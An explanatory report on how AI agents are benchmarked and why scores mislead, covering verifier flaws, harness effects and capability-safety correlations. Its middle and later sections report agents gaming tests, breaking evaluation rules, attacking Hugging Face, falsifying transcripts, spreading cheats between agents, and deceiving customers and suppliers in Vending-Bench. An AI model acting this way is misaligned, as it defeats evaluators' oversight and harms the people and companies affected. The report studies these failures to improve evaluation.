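The best-known interactive test today is ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize. It consists of small, video-game-like environments without instructions, so an agent must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Some of the games are hidden to prevent memorisation. The score depends on whether the agent finishes and how many actions it needs.

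When ARC Prize (2026) awarded a first progress prize for the test, it said that these games remained hard for AI, but top scores rose sharply within months. According to ARC Prize's results list, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. Some other new models still scored far lower. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%, although it scored 81.7% on the previous version of the test, which has no interactive games.

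The harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the 99.9% score shows what this model can do with more support. The results list gives GPT-6 99.95%, which matches the result with the second harness, so other scores near 100% may also depend on a harness suited to the model.

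ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, but with the second harness GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The organisation doesn't regard this as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike much of the real world.

Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle opened in August 2025, has language models play against each other. OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess exhibition, but Chessdom, a chess news site, reported that the ranking came from at least 40 games between each pair of models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* had promised over a hundred. The number of games matters when models are closely matched. If two models are equally strong and never draw, their measured win rate is accurate only to within about 15 percentage points after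 40 games, and about 10 after 100.

Game Arena later added poker, which tests decisions under risk, and Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to identify a secret group of werewolves. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led every ranking. The Werewolf standings in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* date from 22 January 2026 and predate all the models that led other rankings late that year. Google presents Werewolf as research towards agents that can guard against bad actors. But a model playing a werewolf has to deceive the other players to win, so a high rating reflects skill at lying as well as at catching liars.

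## How AI agents are scored in task environments, and how the scores go wrong

Whoever builds a software repair task must also write a verifier to check whether the agent succeeded, because software repair has no rules that determine this, as a game does, and any mistakes in the verifier cause mistakes in the score.

### The same tasks for training and testing

Developers also train language-model agents in task environments, with the verifier's 1 or 0 as the reward. The agent attempts each task several times, and the developer adjusts the model to make the actions in the better attempts more likely. One common method compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

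advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the task

If two of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a set of 1,087 coding tasks. A model solved 379 of them on every attempt and 138 on none, so with this method it would learn only from the other 570.

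A faulty verifier makes test scores wrong. It does more harm in training, because the model learns to repeat whatever passed. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

### How a wrong fix passes

Suppose a program has a function that should return the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value once they are in order. A user reports that it goes wrong when the list has an even number of entries. For 1 and 3 it returns 3, when it should return 2, the point halfway between them. The verifier runs two tests:

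1. For the list 1, 3, the function must return 2. The old code fails this test.
2. For the list 5, 1, 3, the function must return 3. The old code passes this one, and the fix must not break it.

An agent that misunderstands the problem might make the function return the average instead of the median. The average of 1 and 3 is 2, and the average of 5, 1 and 3 is 3, so both tests pass and the episode scores 1. But for 1, 2, 9 the median is 2 and the new function returns 4, so the agent has broken a case that used to work. Another agent might add a line that returns 2 whenever the list is exactly 1, 3, which also scores 1 without fixing the bug. The first agent made an honest mistake and the second hacked the reward, but the verifier gives both the same score as a correct fix.

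A third test using 1, 2, 9 would expose the average, but exposing the special case takes another list of even length, such as 4 and 10. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* added tests in this way on a large scale. Two families of language models judged patches (proposed changes to the code) that had passed the existing tests, and looked for an input that made each one fail. The researchers turned these inputs into new tests, keeping a test only if the official fix and every patch not judged wrong passed it. That produced 493 tests for 143 tasks. The models' judgements were imperfect. When two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches judged wrong, one agreed with the models on 10 and the other on 12.

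Wrong patches pass quite often. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI had people check in 2024. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS project wrote stronger tests for these tasks and reran 11,041 patches that had passed. The new tests rejected 2,184, about 20%. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites a finding that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the official fix, though such patches aren't always wrong. It also notes that the 93 people who originally checked 1,699 candidate tasks looked for tests that reject good patches but didn't look for tests that accept bad ones.

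### The hardest tasks are often the broken ones

Stronger tests can also fail correct work. In the median example, a test might require a particular error message for an empty list, although the user's report never mentioned one. SWE-ABS revised or removed new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests were tied to details of the official fix.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looked for such requirements in SWE-bench Verified's own tests. It flagged 13% of the tasks that an engineer could fix within 15 minutes, 25% of those needing up to an hour, and 58% of those needing longer. Among tasks that none of the top 30 entries had solved, regrading changed the result for 73% of patches on flagged tasks and for none of the 30 patches on unflagged ones. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, likewise found that a task no leading agent solves is "often not hard but broken".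 Broken tasks matter most near the top of a leaderboard, where the models have all solved the easy tasks and their order depends on the few that remain.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its announcement, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The Chinese version, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), reports that OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions. Those tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

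In July, OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, while five software engineers reviewed it separately. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Some tests were too strict, some instructions were misleading or left out requirements, and some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers labeled 9.4% of the benchmark with that last fault and the agent-assisted review labeled 4.1%, which suggests that weak tests are harder to spot than unfair ones.

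The highest pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70%. To reach 80.3%, the best model must also have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed the unstated requirements, submitted partial fixes that passed weak tests, or seen the answers before.

### Changing the harness

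*HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Arena published on 16 September 2026, tested how much the harness matters. Researchers from Arena and the University of California, Berkeley, ran seven models in each of three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Pi. They ran each of the 21 combinations three times on the same 60 tasks, 30 chosen at random from each of two benchmarks, with at most 100 turns per attempt. They used the benchmarks' official verifiers and applied one price list to every harness. Success rates barely changed with the harness, but the cost of similar results differed by up to a factor of five.

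Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a difference of several points. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) also ran the same harness twice for comparison. Across seven models and three harnesses, changing the harness altered about as many results as repeating the run. Where they had enough data to limit the possible difference in score between harnesses, it was at most 2 to 5 points. Exceptions included a harness called OpenCode, which trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

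Other tests found much larger effects. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, ran OpenAI models on SWE-Bench Pro in Codex and in Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line, and reported the scores in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of ordinary digital tasks, ran one model in four harnesses.

| Model | Test | Weaker harness | Stronger harness |
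|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-Bench Pro | 50.5% (Terminus-2) | 54.7% (Codex) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | SWE-Bench Pro | 38.3% (Terminus-2) | 50.7% (Codex) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-Bench Pro | 37.4% (Terminus-2) | 52.1% (Codex) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | EverydayBench | 13.0% (Qwen Code) | 32.5% (Codex) |

The full GPT-5.4 led the nano version by 13 points with Terminus-2 but by less than 3 with Codex, so anyone deciding whether to pay for the larger model would draw opposite conclusions from the two results.

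*How good is your harness?* found that choosing the best harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 helped about as much as choosing the best model. *HarnessTax* used the same benchmark, so the tasks alone can't explain why the two papers disagree. The range of harnesses compared is a more likely explanation. Three polished coding products differ little on average, but a bare harness, or one built around another company's model, can lower scores a lot. The large gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 fits this explanation, since one of the harnesses discarded the model's earlier reasoning.

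Averages can hide effects that cancel out. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private tasks and found success rates of 48.8% in Anthropic's own harness and 50% in a neutral one. But Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind on repository tasks and nearly 24 points ahead on contest problems. Arjmandi chose that division after seeing the data, so the result needs another test.

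### Attempts and budgets

If a model has probability p of solving a task, its chances over k independent attempts are:

at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

success every time = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 50% of attempts has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, and a 12.5% chance of succeeding all three times. A leaderboard that counts the best of three therefore can't be compared with one that counts single attempts. The chance of at least one success suits a user who can recognise a good answer and discard the rest, while the chance of succeeding every time suits a company that runs the agent overnight with nobody checking.

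*A Data Engineering Benchmark for AI Agents*, from the data company Snowflake, reports that Snowflake's own harness with Claude Opus 5 solved 73.8% of tasks on an average attempt and 64.1% on all three attempts. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have solved only 40% on all three. The model evidently solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, so a second attempt would help this agent less than it would if the tasks were equally difficult. Snowflake sells the harness, so its claim to have beaten the others needs outside confirmation.

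Scores also depend on how much time and computing an agent gets. On EverydayBench, GPT-5.5 passed 22.1% of tasks at high reasoning effort and 18.2% at medium. The percentages imply 77 tasks, so the difference is three tasks and could be chance. Arjmandi looked at 81 runs that had hit the time limit and found that 22 already contained a passing patch. A tester measuring correct code would count those 22 as successes, but one measuring whether an agent can tell when it has finished would not.

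### Leaked answers

A public benchmark's tasks and answers can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI gave this as its second reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified, and compared it to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. The benchmark's bugs come from open-source projects, whose official fixes are on the web and can be collected as training data. A model that has memorized a fix will pass, but its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a new bug.

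Agents can also look up answers during the test. CAIS found that some agents on SWE-Bench Pro looked up the official fix in the project's history or online. It hid the history and blocked access to the site that hosts the projects, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from project histories.

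Private tasks, like Arjmandi's, reduce both problems. But outsiders can't inspect them, so they wouldn't know if a third of a private benchmark were broken.

### Every model that AISI tested tried to cheat

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills by having them find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it checked sometimes broke those rules, although no prompt encouraged it. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked systems outside the task, and some probed the testing software for the answer.

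The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models tested were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat at a rate of 14.1%. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026), a news digest, gives a rate of 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These rates count only attempts that AISI detected, and its automated monitor may have missed others. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, so AISI thinks the details of training matter a good deal.

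In one case, AISI had made a task impossible by setting it up incorrectly. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

### Eleven hours or 270

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a logistic curve to the agent's results. The curve can be written as:

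P(success) = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^s)

The horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and s determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is another form of the arena formula, with the task in place of the opponent.

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. News coverage often reported only two figures from the test, about 11 hours and over 270 hours, but METR (2026) also published a third.

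| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first figure is about a day and a half of a person's work, and the last is nearly seven weeks. The estimates differ so much because few tasks determine the upper end of the curve. METR (2026) had expanded its collection to 228 tasks that January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, so reclassifying the results on a handful of these can change the horizon greatly.

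None of the three rules for scoring cheating is quite right. Counting every cheat as a failure can underestimate an agent's ability, because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. If agents cheat mostly on tasks they can't otherwise solve, excluding cheats removes the attempts that would most likely have failed. In this case, excluding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

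METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best models of the time, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The most defensible single figure is 11 hours, provided it is reported with its interval, which extends up to 40 hours.

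### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI later let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

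METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. The first reports, such as one in The Decoder, had said that the agents were trying to steal solutions. Many had received tasks that were impossible because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited, which the benchmark's designers had not intended. The agents soon had answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they believed, wrongly as far as METR could tell, that it would also check how they had obtained them. They then put most of their effort into getting past that check.

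In this case, impossible tasks gave hundreds of capable agents a shared reason to attack the test, whereas evaluators usually expect such tasks only to lower everyone's score a little. Believing that the verifier was stricter did not lead the agents to give up and report failure. Agents had also falsified small passages in about 7% of the transcripts that METR assessed, which is a problem because reading transcripts is the main way to catch cheating.

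The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The scale of the incident is well established, but the motive is an interpretation of what the agents in the transcripts wrote.

### Cheating that spreads

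*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how agents influence one another. The tasks were programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed. For example, a test might require a median function to return 5 for the list 1, 3, when the correct answer is 2. The instructions forbade special cases for the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified.

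When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submitted work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of the agents that later saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

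Marking the cheat as rejected did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but when 172 agents then saw these cheats, 59 of the agents still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, both probably true: an accepted cheat looks like permission, and even a rejected one shows the agent how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass.

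Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller (39% compared with 32%). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

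About four fifths of the agents were copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so it would be rash to rank companies on this result. The Hugging Face agents also had impossible tasks and a place to share methods, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to experiments.

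### What a successful cheat measures

When an agent passes a coding test by copying the official fix, its score overstates its ability to fix bugs. The cheat may still be evidence of other skills, depending on how difficult it was. Hard-coding the answer for one list takes almost no skill, while breaking into another company's systems takes a great deal. Zero would have been the correct score for an agent given an impossible ExploitGym task, but it would have greatly underestimated what such agents could do to a real company.

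AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine hacking evaluation that AISI ran on 28 July 2026, in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". To see the agents' full ability, AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters.

An evaluator therefore needs both a score that counts cheats as failures, to estimate the intended skill, and a list of what each cheat achieved and which protections it got past. METR's 270-hour figure for GPT-5.6 Sol can't serve as either, because it counts long software projects as completed even when the model cheated on them, and it doesn't measure how difficult the cheats were.

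### Which remedies work

The obvious first step is to repair broken tasks, since impossible ones led to some of the worst behaviour. Keeping some tests hidden also helps, because an agent can't write a special case for an input it has never seen. A better verifier can change scores too. The strengthened SWE-bench tests rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed the original tests.

Asking the agent whether it cheated does not work well. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI instead combines an automated monitor with people who read the transcripts. It knows of no published result of its own that was inflated by an undetected cheat, which is reassuring, but some cheats may have gone unnoticed. Reading transcripts also takes time, which evaluators often lack before a release.

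Vaid measured how several changes affected the share of agents that cheated.

| Change | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note admitting that the test was faulty (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
| The same note (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 95% | 81% |
| A teammate's warning in the team chat, with the cheat not marked as accepted | 64% | 21% |
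| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |

The timing of a chat warning made a large difference. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the shared record had not yet labelled the cheat, but 82% did if it already listed the cheat as accepted. Repeating the warning also reduced cheating. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests that researchers test whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading.

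AISI thinks training models not to cheat would be a more fundamental solution, but possibly a difficult one. Success would also be hard to confirm. GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. METR might worry more if a later model cheated much less, because it would be hard to tell whether the model had become honest or learned to avoid detection.

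## Why a high capability score does not show that a model is safe

Even if evaluators repaired every broken task, caught every cheat and ran enough trials to rank the models with confidence, a company would learn which agent was best at the work. The ranking would not show that this agent was safe, though many people would infer that it was. The best agent can be expected to make the fewest mistakes only on tasks like the ones in the test. Being able to do a task without mistakes also does not mean that an agent will tend to do what its users want. And an agent that does what its users want can still harm other people, such as the owner of a phone that a user wants to break into.

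### What else determines harm

Capability sets a limit on the harm that a model can do. How much harm occurs also depends on the model's propensity, its safeguards and its exposure, meaning how many tasks people give it and what they let it reach. A rough formula puts these together:

expected harm = number of tasks × chance of a harmful attempt × chance that safeguards miss it × chance that it succeeds × damage

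Suppose that an agent handles a million office tasks and that on one in 1,000 it tries to overwrite records it has no permission to change. Safeguards stop 90% of those attempts, and only 20% of the remaining 100 do any damage, so 20 sets of records are damaged. A stronger model tries this half as often, so only 50 attempts get past the same safeguards, but 80% of those succeed and it damages 40 sets. If companies then give it five times as many tasks because of its high score, it damages 200, ten times as many as the weaker model, even though it is half as likely to attempt an overwrite on any given task.

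These numbers are invented, and different ones could favour the stronger model. A weak agent also does harm by accident, such as by misreading a folder's name and deleting the wrong files, and a more capable agent should do that less often. But a capability score measures at most the chance of success, usually on harmless tasks, so anyone who wants to know the other terms has to measure them separately.

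### $655 in refunds against $8.54

We can sometimes learn little about a model's conduct from its score. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation from the start-up Andon Labs, a model gets $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, setting prices and answering customers' complaints. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the headline score is the money left at the end, averaged over several runs. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

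In the competitive round of July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with a balance of about $7,400 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000, far ahead of Kimi K3 at about $3,200, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. But according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over six runs and Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and had no clear penalty.

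The difference in refunds is about $108 a run, less than 2% of either balance. It would have little effect on a ranking by money, and that effect would favor the model that kept the customers' money.

GPT-5.6 Sol also behaved badly, in ways that a comparison of refunds alone would miss. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that it persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the new price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Claude Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, although GPT-5.6 Sol had broken it first. Over all six runs, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

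In the next round, in September, no model fixed prices, but every model deceived its suppliers. The table combines the competitive results with the conduct described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Balance over four competitive games | Treatment of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | Made up past prices and misled suppliers about agreed terms |
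| Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 ended with balances within $200 of each other. A company could learn almost nothing from those balances about which model to choose, and it would need different controls for each.

Models that score higher in these tests do not consistently behave better or worse. In the spring, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer in the competitive version and still earned more than Claude Opus 4.7, which refunded none. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then reported that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier versions and earned less. The following month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour.

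The test is biased towards bad behaviour. Andon Labs tells the models to do whatever it takes to make money, and in the July round the management answered every complaint with the same automatic reply and never stepped in. The lab's researchers regard the results as observations, too few to compare the models' trustworthiness with confidence. The results do show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on the situation. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had announced days before the July findings appeared that Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. Both findings could be correct, since a model can be honest in most conversations and still lie to a supplier when its only goal is profit.

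### Do abler models behave better?

There are good reasons to expect capability and safety to rise together. A more capable model is better at working out what a user meant, remembering a restriction after hours of work, and noticing that a command would delete the wrong files. Developers make models safer partly by giving them written rules, and a model that follows instructions well should follow those too. If so, a capability score might be a fair substitute for a safety score.

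In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined each model's results on standard capability tests into a single score and checked how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated closely. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) gives the example of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. However, the correlation with capability was negative for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that tests for unethical and power-seeking choices.

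If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit whatever the cause. But it is a mistake to count that benefit both as capability and as independent evidence of safety. A later benchmark, MASK, tried to separate honesty from knowledge by first establishing what a model believes, then pressuring it to say something else. More capable models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest.

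PropensityBench, which Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model chooses to use simulated tools that would do dangerous work for it. Every model gets these tools, so differences in dangerous skill do not affect the comparison. The 5,874 scenarios cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, and attempts by an AI system to copy itself or gain resources. The model is told which tool is forbidden and is then put under increasing pressure, for example from a deadline or a shortage of money.

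Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 chose the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79%, though both were near the top of LMArena's text ranking in the summer of 2025. The average across the models tested was about 47% under pressure and about 19% without it. Models with higher arena scores were only slightly safer overall. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but such a wide gap between two leading models is strong evidence against using a model's rank to judge how likely it is to behave unsafely.

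Petrova and Burden's own study offers the best support for the opposing case. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery, privacy protection and acceptance of correction. Many scenarios last several turns and get harder if the model starts to give way. In one, a user defends a flawed business plan by claiming experience with a start-up accelerator, and the model passes if it maintains its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations from 1 to 5, and 4 or higher counted as a pass.

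Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. To measure this, Petrova and Burden used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 37 scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum explained 60.2% of the variance, about eight times as much as the next one. They call it a general alignment factor, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests.

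This factor had a correlation of 0.72 with a capability index from the research group Epoch AI across the 19 models that had both scores, so capability accounts for about 52% of the variance in alignment. If both measures follow bell curves, the more capable of two randomly chosen models will also be the better aligned one about three-quarters of the time. That is well above chance, but it is a poor basis for trusting a particular model. With only 19 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9.

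The results within each company also mostly support the opposing case. Google's and Alibaba's larger or newer models generally scored higher. But Mistral Large 3 came last of all 24 models, below Mistral Small 3.2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, which led LMArena's text ranking when Google released it in November 2025, passed 70.9% of the scenarios, while the much smaller GPT-5 Mini passed 79.2%.

It is also unclear why capability and alignment are correlated. More capable models may better understand what people want from them, or the companies that can afford the most computing may also spend the most on safety training. If spending is the cause, a buyer would have no reason to expect a capable model to be better aligned when its developer neglected safety training. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the general factor might exist because developers apply similar training to many behaviours.

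There are two further reasons to be cautious about the general factor. First, although the AI judge's scores agreed well with people's on a sample of 50 conversations, with a correlation of 0.84, the judge and the people seldom agreed on which faults had occurred. Second, self-preservation had a weight of −0.11 in the factor, which is so close to zero that the two are probably unrelated. Petrova and Burden take the negative weight to mean that better-aligned models are less self-preserving, but on a scale where 5 is the best conduct, it would mean the opposite. If self-preservation is unrelated to the factor, a high general score would be weak evidence about whether a model resists being shut down, which is one of the behaviours people most need to know about.

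Models with high overall scores also had specific weaknesses. The three best models all did worst on robustness, which covers deliberate attempts to get round a model's training. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the overall leader, averaged 4.88 on refusing harmful requests and related behaviour but 4.03 on robustness. It passed 90.0% of all scenarios and failed about 90. The scenarios deliberately apply unusual pressure, so this result does not mean the model would fail in one of every ten ordinary conversations.

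More capable models have since continued to misbehave in experiments. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, helped with fraud and mislabelled data while working as autonomous agents. These case studies show that such failures happen, but provide little evidence of how often.

### A safety measure that lowered a score

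Some safety measures work by making a model less capable, which directly lowers its scores. Moonshot took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company found cyberattack material had gotten into its training text and reinforcement learning environments. Moonshot removed this material from both and kept the general coding exercises.

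Moonshot then compared the result with a similar version that it had trained without these precautions. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. A leaderboard of hacking skill would rank the unfiltered version higher, and so might a general coding leaderboard that includes security tasks. Models similarly lose Arena votes for some refusals, but a model that refuses may still have the skill to comply.

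The lower score doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is safe either. Even with filtering, the model outperformed its predecessor on the same hacking test. An attacker may also need only one success. If every attempt had an independent 81% chance, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the unfiltered version. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so a second attempt helps less than this, but the filtering still leaves a great deal of skill in place.

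Filtering during training made particular sense for Moonshot because it was going to publish the model's weights. Once people download the weights, Moonshot can't monitor how they use the model or stop them from removing filters that sit on top of it. Teaching the model a skill it never learned is harder, although someone with enough suitable data could try. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. This standard is relative, like a place on a leaderboard, so as other developers release stronger models, Moonshot can too, however much harm its models could do.

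### Three thousand trials without a failure

Testing for harmful behaviour directly avoids many of these problems, but a clean result can still hide a serious risk. Suppose that an agent completes 3,000 test tasks and never destroys a user's data. If the true chance of its doing so on any one task is p, then:

chance of no failures in n tasks = (1 − p)^n

If a model's failure rate p is 1 in 1,000, it has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. A test with that result therefore rules out higher failure rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. In general, if a model has no failures in n trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the same confidence level.

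Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 10,000 failures over 10 million tasks. The table gives the same calculation for several possible rates.

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 trials show no failure | Expected failures in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 99.7% | 10 |

The true rate could also be zero, and an evaluator can't distinguish that from 1 in 100,000 with this test. Ruling out rates above one in a million this way would take about 3 million trials with no failures. Most benchmarks are far smaller. An agent that attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified without a destructive act could still commit one in every 167 tasks on average.

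The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 trials were 100 repeats of 30 situations, and the agent behaved the same way each time it met the same situation, they would provide little more evidence than 30 trials. With no failures in 30 trials, the failure rate could still be almost 1 in 10. Attackers also break the assumption, because they look for situations in which a model fails. KataGo beat nearly every ordinary opponent but lost to a program that researchers had trained to find its weakness. If a model fails once in 1,000 attempts on average, even an unskilled attacker who retries a request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure.

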